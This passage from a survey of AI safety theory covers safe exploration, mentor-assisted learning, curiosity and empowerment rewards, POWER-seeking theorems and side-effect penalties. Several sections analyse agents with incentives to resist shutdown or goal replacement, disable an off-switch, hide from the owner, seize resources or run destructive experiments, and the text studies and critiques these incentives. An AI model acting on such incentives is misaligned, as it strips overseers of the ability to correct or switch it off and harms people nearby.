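Asymptotic optimality concerns behaviour over unlimited time, and the theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t takes about 14 exploratory steps in its first million steps and 21 in its first billion. If each exploratory step has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the total risk is about 1.4 per cent after a million steps and 2.1 per cent after a billion. That might well be acceptable for a robot with a ten-year working life. But the disaster comes early where dangers are as common as in the grids.

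The agent also has to do well in every computable environment, including those where the 51st attempt differs from the first 50, so it has to repeat every experiment forever. It would not have to do this if it could assume a fixed MDP. The reward-free algorithms make this assumption and stop once their error is small enough. This limits the number of attempts, but a single attempt can still destroy or disable the agent.

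An agent can also give up on becoming optimal. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The prior probability that it gives 0 forever is one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the outset raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1/103. Trying it again is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never does. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on.

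That seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding endless experiments, but it does not guarantee safety. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that AIXI's starting beliefs determine whether it avoids a trap or heads for it.

### How much help an agent needs

In general, an agent cannot achieve even the more practical aim of being almost as safe as a mentor over a fixed number of steps while asking for help less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although its mentor never would.

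The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the risky action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

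Asking for help works if the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then imitate the mentor in familiar situations and ask for help when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. As the number of steps grows, both its total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps in which it asks for help approach zero.

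The 2025 paper extends this to earning rewards in an MDP without restarts. The agent is compared with a mentor that starts from the same state but acts separately, so an agent that falls down the stairs cannot count as a success. The number of requests for help grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has.

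An agent without a mentor has to do nothing when in doubt. Liaw and Plaut show that if such an agent always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. But if every situation it meets is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to learn and can do no better than never act.

### Staying within a mentor's experience

Ebtekar and Cohen address Mentee's other weakness, that it may do something disastrous when acting on its own beliefs. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that they could fall to −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue in familiar circumstances, but it believes that anything unprecedented might be followed by −L forever. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is 999, this happens as soon as the agent assigns a probability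 of one in 500 to permanent disaster.

They prove that if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never be the first to cause any given event that a short program could recognise. This covers simple harms that nobody listed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gave a similar result earlier, also without defining "bad" mathematically. But the required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, and recognising a broken vase from camera images may take a very long program. The agent is also uncomputable, so any real system could only approximate it.

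The agent also learns from mentors at random times, and eventually does about as well as the best of them at almost every step. This can take a lot of supervision. With the proof's schedule and the Mentee experiment's discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps.

The same caution also prevents Ebtekar and Cohen's agent from achieving unexpectedly good outcomes that require better performance than any mentor can manage. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can prove them safe. Variety in a mentor's actions may matter more than skill, since, as Plaut and colleagues report, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can still approach optimal performance if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, at least when there are finitely many states.

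If a robot trains before its owner has chosen its job, its mentor's habits determine which jobs it will be ready for. The agent in the 2025 paper could train this way because it never sees a reward and its guarantee holds for every reward function. But it is only guaranteed to score nearly as well as its mentor. If the caretaker who trains the robot patrols the corridors and never carries a letter, the robot can meet that standard without delivering any letters, even if it is later assigned to deliver the post.

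## Agents rewarded only for learning

Designers who have not yet chosen a goal for an agent could give it the goal of learning until they choose another. Reward-free algorithms use temporary rewards for exploring, but only to collect data. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) went further and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent needs no teacher or outside reward, which makes it more autonomous than AIXI.

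### Surprise and information

A knowledge-seeking agent keeps a list of environments it might be in. Let w(ν) be the probability it gives to environment ν, and let ν(e) be the probability of observing e next if ν is the real one. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e). An *entropy-seeking* agent earns

−log₂ ξ(e),

which is large when it sees something it thought unlikely. An *information-seeking* agent earns

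H(w) − H(w | e),

where H is entropy. Its reward is the fall in its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

For example, an agent might choose which of two coins to flip. It knows that the first is fair and that the second is bent and lands on one side 90 per cent of the time, but it does not know which side. At first it gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, so either flip produces one bit of surprise. The agent gains no information from the fair coin, because its beliefs stay the same. If the bent coin lands heads, the agent becomes 90 per cent confident that the coin favours heads, and the entropy of its belief about the favoured side falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. The other 0.47 bits of surprise are noise, which would remain even if the agent knew everything about the coin. In general, expected surprise is the sum of expected information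 gain and average noise.

A second flip of the bent coin would bring only 0.68 bits of surprise on average, so the entropy-seeking agent switches to the fair coin and flips it forever, gaining one bit each time. The information-seeking agent keeps flipping the bent coin for smaller and smaller gains, and can never gain more than one bit in total.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrated this in a simulated 10 by 10 maze where a tile next to the starting point showed random symbols. The entropy-seeking agent and a similar agent with the reward −ξ(e) stopped exploring and watched the tile. The information-seeking agent explored normally.

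In a maze with one reward dispenser and without the noisy tile, how much the information-seeking agent explored depended on what it treated as unknown. When it was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, it explored 77 per cent of the maze on average in 200 steps. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it wandered at random. When it treated the contents of each tile as a separate unknown, it explored 99 per cent.

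Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a reward-maximising Bayesian agent learns how well its own policy does, but generally not what would happen if it acted differently. An information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which is an advantage if its real goal will come later. In its ideal form, the information-seeking agent considers every computable environment, so no real computer can run it exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite horizon, a program could eventually settle on nearly optimal actions, but nobody could tell when it had done so.

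Engineers who build curiosity into neural networks often reward prediction errors, which creates the same attraction to noise. They call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen showing static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, consider it still unsolved, because an agent with limited data cannot easily tell randomness from something it hasn't learned yet. Their method rewards improvement in prediction instead. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update, and the agent's reward is that estimate minus its current error. Static is as unpredictable after the update as before, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In a simulated 3D maze, their agent explored more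 states than agents using earlier methods.

### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues tested common curiosity rewards on a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first move commits it permanently to inspection or play. If it picks inspection, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays dark from then on. If it picks play, it doesn't get this information, but the display stays on and the agent can choose which of two digits appears, each time in one of two colours at random. The agent already knows how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

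By Blackwell's standard, inspection is strictly more informative than play. An agent that inspects can simulate the display readings by tossing a coin for the colours, and it has the same record of the alarm as an agent that plays. But an agent that plays can't recover the answer inspection would have given. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, so in the worst case the agent can do no better than guess.

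Suppose the agent earns more for observations it has seen less often. The first sighting of a digit and colour earns 1 point, the second 1/√2, the third 1/√3 and so on. After inspection, nearly every reading is the same, and the agent can earn at most about 20 points in 100 steps. With the display on, it sees more variety and can earn about 30. Over any fixed period of 64 steps or more, the best policy is always to skip inspection.

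An agent that seeks surprise also chooses play. The first reading brings two bits of surprise in either mode, because the random reading in play mode is as unpredictable as the answer from inspection. After that, each display reading brings one bit in play mode and none after inspection. The agent chooses play at every discount factor below 1, so making it more patient does not help.

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent can influence what it will observe. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting observation:

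max I(actions; observation),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. A robot facing four doors to four recognisably different rooms has two bits of empowerment, and a robot in a locked, empty cupboard has none. In the alarm environment, the agent has one bit whenever it can choose the digit, and loses this control if it inspects. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore chooses play.

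The remaining rewards measure how much the agent's beliefs change at each step. One is information gain. The others add up changes in the probability of each possible world. The Brier reward uses the squares of these changes, the Absolute reward uses their sizes, and the Hellinger reward uses the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, one quarter that it rings at the first opportunity, one eighth at the second, and so on.

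| Reward | Best first choice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | Play | Any fixed period of 64 steps or more; a tie over unlimited time |
| Surprise | Play | Any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | Play | Any discount factor below 1, or a long-run average |
| Information gain, Brier | Inspection | Any discount factor below 1, or any fixed period; a tie over unlimited time without discounting |
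| Absolute, Hellinger | Inspection | Any discount factor below 1, or unlimited time without discounting |

Over unlimited time, information gain and the Brier reward both score listening and inspection equally, because an agent that keeps listening eventually hears any alarm that will ring. Its average uncertainty falls to zero, and its total information gain approaches two bits, the same as from inspection. But it can never rule out a later alarm.

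The Absolute and Hellinger rewards avoid this tie but fail in another example, where an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Under the Absolute reward, learning all four at once earns 1.875 points, while learning three separately earns 1 point each, for a total of 3. The agent therefore chooses to learn less, as long as its discount factor is at least 0.9. It makes the same choice under the Hellinger reward. An agent rewarded for information gain learns all four bits, because without discounting its total reward depends only on its uncertainty at the start and end, not on the number of steps.

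Rewards for variety also failed in separate examples where one action revealed an unknown fact about the environment. An agent that maximised the variety of states it visited never took that action. Another, which maximised the unpredictability of its actions and their results, took it only a third of the time.

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward always favour strictly better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each one a positive probability and does not discount future rewards. They also propose a score that works for any set of worlds, based on how well the evidence from one policy can reproduce the results of other experiments. No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, so they tested simplified versions.

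### Twenty-two classes of small worlds

The tests used 22 classes of worlds, each with four or eight possibilities. The researchers used each method to choose a policy that collected evidence for three steps. They then calculated how well that evidence could reproduce the results of each of the 32,768 possible four-step experiments, and scored the policy on the hardest one.

One simplified score averaged the errors in reproducing all 128 three-step experiments. Policies that minimised this average did better than policies that maximised the Brier reward in 18 classes, tied in two and did worse in two. Another policy minimised the largest error instead, while keeping the Brier reward at least as high as under the averaging policy. It did better than the averaging policy in 15 classes and worse in six. In 21 of the 22 classes, neither policy's evidence could fully replace the other's, so the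 better choice depends on the later goal.

They also tested whether longer exploration could reproduce six reference experiments, one chosen by each method, with an error of at most 0.02. The table shows the number of classes in which each method reproduced all six.

| What the policy optimised | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 4 | 16 |
| Average error | 4 | 14 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
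| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Rarely seen observations | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |

These results are weak evidence for replacing information gain in practice. The researchers designed the comparisons after looking at the cases, and all the policies were calculated from known probabilities rather than learned. In an earlier benchmark with ten classes, a similar score never beat the Brier reward, with five ties and five losses.

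### What the agent values

An information-seeking robot in the office would value the vase and the cleaner only for what it could still learn from them. If the robot is unsure whether the vase would survive a fall, it has a reason to push the vase off the table. Once it knows how such vases break, it has no reason either to break another or to avoid breaking one. It might also block the cleaner's way to see what he would do.

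The robot has a reason to protect itself. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent in a trap has little or nothing left to learn, so it loses all the information it could have gained elsewhere. The robot would also lose future information if it were switched off. If it expects to gain another 100 bits, keeping its owner away from the switch is worth up to 100 bits to it.

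This caution fades as the robot learns. Suppose it estimates a one-in-ten chance that driving off the top stair would wreck it. Trying this would yield about 0.47 bits of information. With 100 bits left to learn elsewhere, the expected loss is 10 bits, so the robot stays away. A patient robot leaves the experiment until last, when it has nothing else to learn and being wrecked would no longer lose it any information. If it survives, it may end up wandering at random, like the agent in the maze, which is also dangerous near a staircase.

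The robot may also resist being given a job. Another week of exploring would teach it more than delivering letters, so if its reward for learning has no end date, it has a reason to stop the owner from replacing that reward. A deadline can remove this motive. The agents that Leike and Hutter analyse have a finite lifetime and count only the information they receive before it ends. If the robot's lifetime ends on Monday morning, when the owner announces its job, it gains nothing by delaying her. It still has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. It also has no reason to leave anything in working order afterwards, so on Sunday night it would take the boiler apart to gain a little more information.

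### From curiosity to power

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that curiosity can itself make an agent seek power. Earlier researchers had explained power-seeking as a way to secure future reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that it also follows from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available, even when power brings no immediate reward advantage. Their argument is mathematical and includes no experiments.

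It starts from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning through every possible future. As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches the optimal one. Hayashi and Takahashi derive an equation of the form

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap,

where the gap measures how far the agent's policy is from the optimal one. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that cannot exceed the true value. Learning closes the gap and so maximises the estimate. They conclude that a universal AI maximises empowerment, and that its pursuit of states with more control often amounts to seeking power.

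This conclusion does not follow from the equation. When the gap closes, the estimate rises to the true empowerment of the agent's present situation, but the agent does not have to move to a situation where it has more empowerment. A robot in a cupboard with one light switch has one bit of empowerment. The estimate could rise from 0.4 bits to the maximum of 1 without the robot leaving the cupboard.

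Another problem is that the derivation treats the probability that the agent took an action, given what happened next, as equal to the probability its policy assigned to that action beforehand. For a single action, this would make empowerment zero, because empowerment measures how much the result reveals about the action.

Maximising reward can also mean giving up control. If a room with no choices gives 1 point per step and a room with four doors gives 0.5, an agent that knows this and maximises reward will enter the first room and stay there.

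Curiosity does not always lead to control either. In the alarm environment, an agent has to give up control of the display to get an answer. An agent that seeks information makes this trade, but one that seeks empowerment does not. Hayashi and Takahashi's example does not separate the two motives, because one of the two regions it compares offers both more control and more information than the other.

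A narrower version of their claim is more convincing. An agent that maximises empowerment prefers situations in which it has more control, and it has none when it is switched off. Whether it seeks power over people depends on which observations count and how far ahead it looks. If only the next few seconds count, a panel of light switches might be enough for the robot. Over a year, keys, money and obedient staff would give it many more outcomes to choose from. An information-seeking agent would want these things only if they helped it learn, just as an agent with some other goal might want information as a means to that goal.

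### Would a curious AI preserve humanity?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make an AI safer. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). According to Dezeen, he proposed this as an alternative to programming an AI with morality, and called it "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety. He reasoned that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (CMSWire). Astral Codex Ten's reply to Musk, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, also quotes his remark that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars".

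The theory of information-seeking agents gives this argument some support. An agent that avoids traps because they end its learning has a similar reason not to destroy humanity, a source of information that it does not yet understand. People keep producing new things to study, and nobody could recreate humanity after destroying it.

Musk's argument that a curious AI would preserve humanity depends on what the AI finds interesting. To an entropy-seeking AI, a screen full of static could be more interesting than a city, and an AI that maximised empowerment would value people for how reliably they responded to it. Even an information-seeking AI might harm the people it studied, because harmful experiments can be informative. Musk's argument doesn't address this harm, since it is only about whether humanity survives.

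His comparison of people with an empty planet also leaves out the AI's alternatives. People use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for telescopes or particle accelerators. For his argument to hold, the AI would have to find people more interesting than the best alternative use of those resources.

The AI might also need only a few people. Suppose it studies people as samples of a single human type, to learn the average of some trait. After it has studied n people, one more gives it about 0.72/n bits of information. That is about 0.0007 bits after a thousand people, and less than a ten-billionth of a bit after eight billion. If the AI instead treats each person as a separate unknown, as one of Aslanides's agents treated each tile, each person remains interesting until the AI has studied them. Musk's argument therefore works only if the AI is curious about individuals and never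 runs out of things to learn about them.

Truth-seeking is a separate property. In a transcript on Readwise, Musk describes it as trying to minimise the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. This standard applies to an AI's beliefs and does not determine how it acts on them, so a robot that knows exactly how a vase will break may still break it.

Finally, developers would have to train the intended kind of curiosity into the AI. In a simulator with no randomness, all surprise comes from the agent's ignorance, so expected surprise and expected information gain are equal at every step. An AI trained only in such a simulator could learn to seek either one, and its developers might not find out which until it encountered randomness.

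## Keeping options open for a goal that comes later

A robot whose only goal is information has no reason to spare the vase once it knows how vases break, but a robot that expects a job on Monday has one, because the job might involve the vase. It can rate any situation by how well it could do from there, on average, over all the jobs the owner might choose. Researchers have used this average both as a safeguard and as a warning, and Turner (2022) does both in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Three chapters are about agents that limit damage by staying able to pursue other goals. In two more, he argues that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, which includes not letting anyone switch it off.

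### POWER in a small building

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call this average POWER. For a state s, it is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards under a given goal, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each further step. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front scales the result so that a reward of 1 at every later step gives a POWER of 1. Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on the rewards of the possible outcomes.

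Suppose the robot is in a lobby with two doors that it can't reopen from the far side. The left door leads to a corridor, from which the robot can enter the post room, the guard room or the plant room. The right door leads to a ramp, from which it can enter only the basement. Once it enters any of these four rooms, it stays there for good.

Suppose each goal gives every place an independent random reward between 0 and 1. From the corridor, the robot can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4. From the ramp, it gets the basement's reward, which averages 1/2. The corridor therefore has a POWER of 3/4 and the ramp 1/2.

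If a far-sighted robot already knows its goal, it goes left whenever the best of the four rooms is on the left, which is true for three quarters of these goals. For the other quarter, it goes to the basement. A robot that cares only about its next step compares the corridor with the ramp and goes left for half the goals.

### What "most goals" means

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be random. Take any goal for which the right door is better, then swap the rewards of the ramp and the corridor, and those of the basement and the post room. The left door is now better. Each goal that favours the right door can be paired in this way with a different goal that favours the left, so at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the left door as the right. If the four rooms have four different rewards and the robot is far-sighted, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour the left door.

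Turner and colleagues prove this for any environment where the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, provided the agent can't reach either set any other way. They also prove that for most goals, in the same sense, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid ending up in any given state for good. Being switched off is usually such a state. If the robot could instead settle in any of 99 other states, only one in a hundred arrangements of rewards would make being switched off the best outcome. In Pac-Man, avoiding the ghosts is best for most goals, even though most of those goals are nothing like the game's real score.

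The proofs cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. They also count every rearrangement of rewards equally, although designers are more likely to specify some goals than others. The step from keeping options open to taking resources from people is only a conjecture in the paper. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that Krakovna and Kramár extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that agents learn in training, and that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

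In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Accepting this result would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless, but replying that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike means giving up the counting that made "off" look unattractive.

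The second reply is more plausible, and it means that the number of states matters only if the agent's goals distinguish between them. Thorstad also argues that rearranged goals reveal little about a real agent. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and he could not easily have had the opposite preference just because some rearrangement of his goals contains it. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict what a trained system will want. It does not affect the theorem itself, which is about how many goals favour an action, not how likely training is to produce each one.

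### When the agent is the one waiting

A robot that has no goal yet has to do the averaging itself. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analysed an agent that learns its true reward function at some random time t. They compare it to a driver between customers, who waits wherever it is easy to pick up the next one. The agent's expected score is the average, over possible announcement times and routes, of

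(1 − γ) × Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ),

where R̄ is the average reward of a state over all the goals the owner might announce. If R̄ is the same everywhere, nothing the agent does affects the first term, so its best policy is simply to maximise the second.

If the owner will announce the goal just after the robot leaves the lobby, a waiting robot always goes left, whereas a quarter of robots that already have goals go right. This result doesn't require the theorem about most goals or an answer to Thorstad's question about which goals training might easily have produced. If the robot may stay in the lobby until the announcement, a patient robot stays, because it can then choose the best of four rooms, which is worth 4/5 on average.

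The two kinds of robot can choose different moves in the same environment. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first move is best for only a third of the goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Most robots that know their goals therefore make the second move, while a robot that will learn its goal one step later makes the first.

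The waiting robot's choice depends on how likely each goal is, not on how many goals it can still reach. Suppose each possible job is worth 1 if the robot can reach the right room and 0 otherwise. If the job has a 70 per cent chance of being in the basement and a 10 per cent chance of being in each of the other three rooms, the robot should go down the ramp, even though it can then reach only the basement. In another form of Dreamland, someone lists a thousand possible jobs, 900 of which are different ways to arrange mops in a cupboard that locks from outside, and treats them all as equally likely. The robot should then shut itself in the cupboard.

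This robot, unlike an information-seeking one, has no reason to delay its owner's announcement, because it can't pursue its real goal until she announces it. But it does have a reason to avoid being switched off for good, because that would leave it with only one possible outcome. In the formal model, the robot cannot influence when the announcement comes, so it cannot hide from the owner or travel too far for her to reach it. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent maximising its own POWER might do either. Their model also treats the announcement as final. If the owner picks the wrong job on Monday and wants to change it on Tuesday, the robot already has a goal, and the theorem about most goals applies to it.

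An AI can also do a lot while it waits for a goal. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, studied a household robot that uses its free time to rearrange things for probable later tasks. In simulated worlds made of blocks, this preparation reduced the total effort the tasks took by 11 per cent. They wrote a list of 20 to 25 possible tasks for each world, and a neural network learned to estimate how much effort the next task would take from any arrangement. The method ignores the effort of preparing, so the robot would move every block in the room for a tiny expected saving, which in an office would mean moving other people's things.

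### A reward for being able to do later tasks

The auxiliary reward that Krakovna and colleagues give their agent for remaining able to do later tasks is nearly the same average. At every step of its present task, it equals

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

F(i), the probability that the next task is to reach state i, is the same for every state. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to get from s to i. Vᵢ(s) is 1 if the agent is already in state i and 0 if it can never get there. D(s) is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that. β is the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its present task.

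Suppose there are five possible later tasks, each ten steps away, and γ is 0.99. Each task is worth 0.99¹⁰, so their average value is also about 0.90. If the robot breaks a vase that two of the tasks require, the average falls to 0.54. Nobody has to list vases as something to protect, but the state has to include whether the vase is intact.

This reward has an unwanted effect when other people are around. If a cleaner is about to eat the last biscuit, the robot has a reason to take it from him, because otherwise it couldn't fetch that biscuit later. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. To test for one, they remove the reward for the present task and check whether the agent would still depart from its default behaviour, such as doing nothing.

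An incentive to keep options open arises easily, even with only two states. Suppose the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, unless the agent acts to keep it in the first. The agent can do either of two later tasks from the first state, but only one of them from the second. It has a reason to keep the world in the first state whenever the task it would otherwise lose is more than 1 − γ times as likely as the other. If γ is 0.99, that includes a task only a fiftieth as likely as the other.

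To remove the incentive, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed the default policy since the start. They call this policy a baseline, but unlike SWEET's baseline, it doesn't have to be safe. It only represents what would have happened anyway. The agent gets credit for a later task only if the copy could do it too. If nothing happens at random, the credit is the smaller of the agent's γᴺ and the copy's γᴺ. While the copy stands idle, the cleaner eats the biscuit, so the robot gets no credit for being able to fetch it and has no reason to take it. The vase survives if the copy does nothing, so the robot still loses credit by breaking it.

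Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes all interference incentives in deterministic worlds, but the problem is unsolved in worlds with randomness. Suppose a visitor has a one-in-ten chance of coming in and knocking over the vase. The robot should let the visitor do so, but should not break the vase itself when no visitor would have come. Judging the robot correctly requires knowing whether the visitor would have come, which is easy to find out in a simulator and usually impossible elsewhere.

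The imaginary copy's starting time also matters. Suppose the robot opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot ought to close it. But if the copy starts afresh at every step, it starts with the door already open once the robot has opened it, so the vase breaks by default and the robot has no reason to prevent that. If the copy has instead done nothing since the beginning, it never opened the door, so the robot has a reason to close it. With this kind of copy, though, a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back on the belt, because the copy never rescued it.

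### The sushi belt and the boxes

The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a plate of sushi moves along a belt towards a person who will eat it, and the agent can reach its goal quickly or take a longer route and remove the plate. In the others, the agent may run into a vase or push boxes into corners where it can't get them out. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training.

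| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks, compared with the default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start fails with the boxes because the task requires an irreversible change, so the agent loses this reward however careful it is. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle them, but it allowed about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward. So the method works when the agent can calculate what it could do later, and becomes less reliable as that calculation gets harder.

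### What this does to exploration

An agent that values its later options has a reason to avoid destructive experiments, but will still carry out some of them. Suppose a robot's owner will choose one of four equally likely jobs, each worth 1 if the robot succeeds. One job requires a vase, and the robot would learn something by smashing it that raises its chance of success at one of the other jobs from 0.5 to 1. Smashing the vase adds 0.5/4 = 0.125 in expected value and loses 0.25, so the robot leaves it alone. If the same knowledge helped equally with all three other jobs, the gain would be 0.375, and the robot would smash the vase.

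The robot can make this calculation only if it already suspects that the vase will break. In the grid worlds, the agents began by moving entirely at random and learned their auxiliary rewards by trial and error over at least 50,000 episodes. The zeros in the table describe their behaviour after this training. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which aims to avoid harm during learning, from their problem of removing the agent's reasons for doing harm. They suggest combining methods for the two.

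The comparison with a default also removes any reason to explore. If the robot has no task yet and its default is to do nothing, the proof that it has no reason to interfere also proves that it can do no better than stay in its dock all week. It needs a separate reward for learning, such as information gain, and someone has to decide how much of that reward would justify losing an option.

Learning also increases what an agent can do, even if the agent leaves the building untouched. Turner and colleagues give an example with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets 1/2 on average. An agent that has found the three easy end states can choose the best of them and gets 3/4, and one that knows about all five gets 5/6. The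 agent's knowledge also changes where it should go. When it knows only the three easy end states, it has more options on the side with two of them, but when it knows all five, it has more on the other side, which has three.

### Whose options count

When an owner is about to switch off her robot, any action that prevents this increases what the robot can do later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Their agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

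R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / scale,

where Qᵢ is the best total the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If only losses counted, a robot could hide in the plant room at closing time without penalty. The future-task reward does not penalise hiding either. The imaginary copy is switched off and can do no later tasks, so the robot's credit is zero whether it hides or not, and any other reward it is pursuing may then tip the balance towards hiding.

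Five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent careful in one of the grid worlds, but the version that compared actions only one step ahead still disabled its off-switch. If it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting and disabling the switch immediately looked almost equally good for its auxiliary goals. At the discount factor in the experiment, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 when it should have been 250. The researchers' remedy is to compare the two choices further into the future.

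Three years later, Turner and colleagues used 1,000 random goals to test how well this kind of agent stays ready for a goal it learns at the tenth step. In a world with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, the careful agent scored higher than an ordinary one for 78 per cent of the goals. In a world with a person walking back and forth, it scored higher for only 49 per cent, and the researchers don't know why the results differ. Random goals may be a poor measure of harm to people, because few of them depend on whether the agent has bumped into anyone.

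All these methods measure what the *agent* could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises both the future-task reward and the penalty on changes in ability for this. Suppose the robot puts the vase in a cupboard and keeps the only key. It can still put flowers in the vase or return it to the table, so its later tasks are nearly as easy as before and it loses almost no credit, but the owner can no longer use her vase. A robot that maximises its own POWER may even have a reason to keep the key, because it can then open the cupboard whenever a job requires it.

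If the robot counted the owner's options instead, it would give her the key. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a person's empowerment were helpful and agents that minimised it were hostile. But to count the owner's options, the robot would need to model what she can do as well as the building. Other people's options may also conflict with hers. If the cleaner needs the cupboard too, someone has to decide how much his access matters compared with hers.

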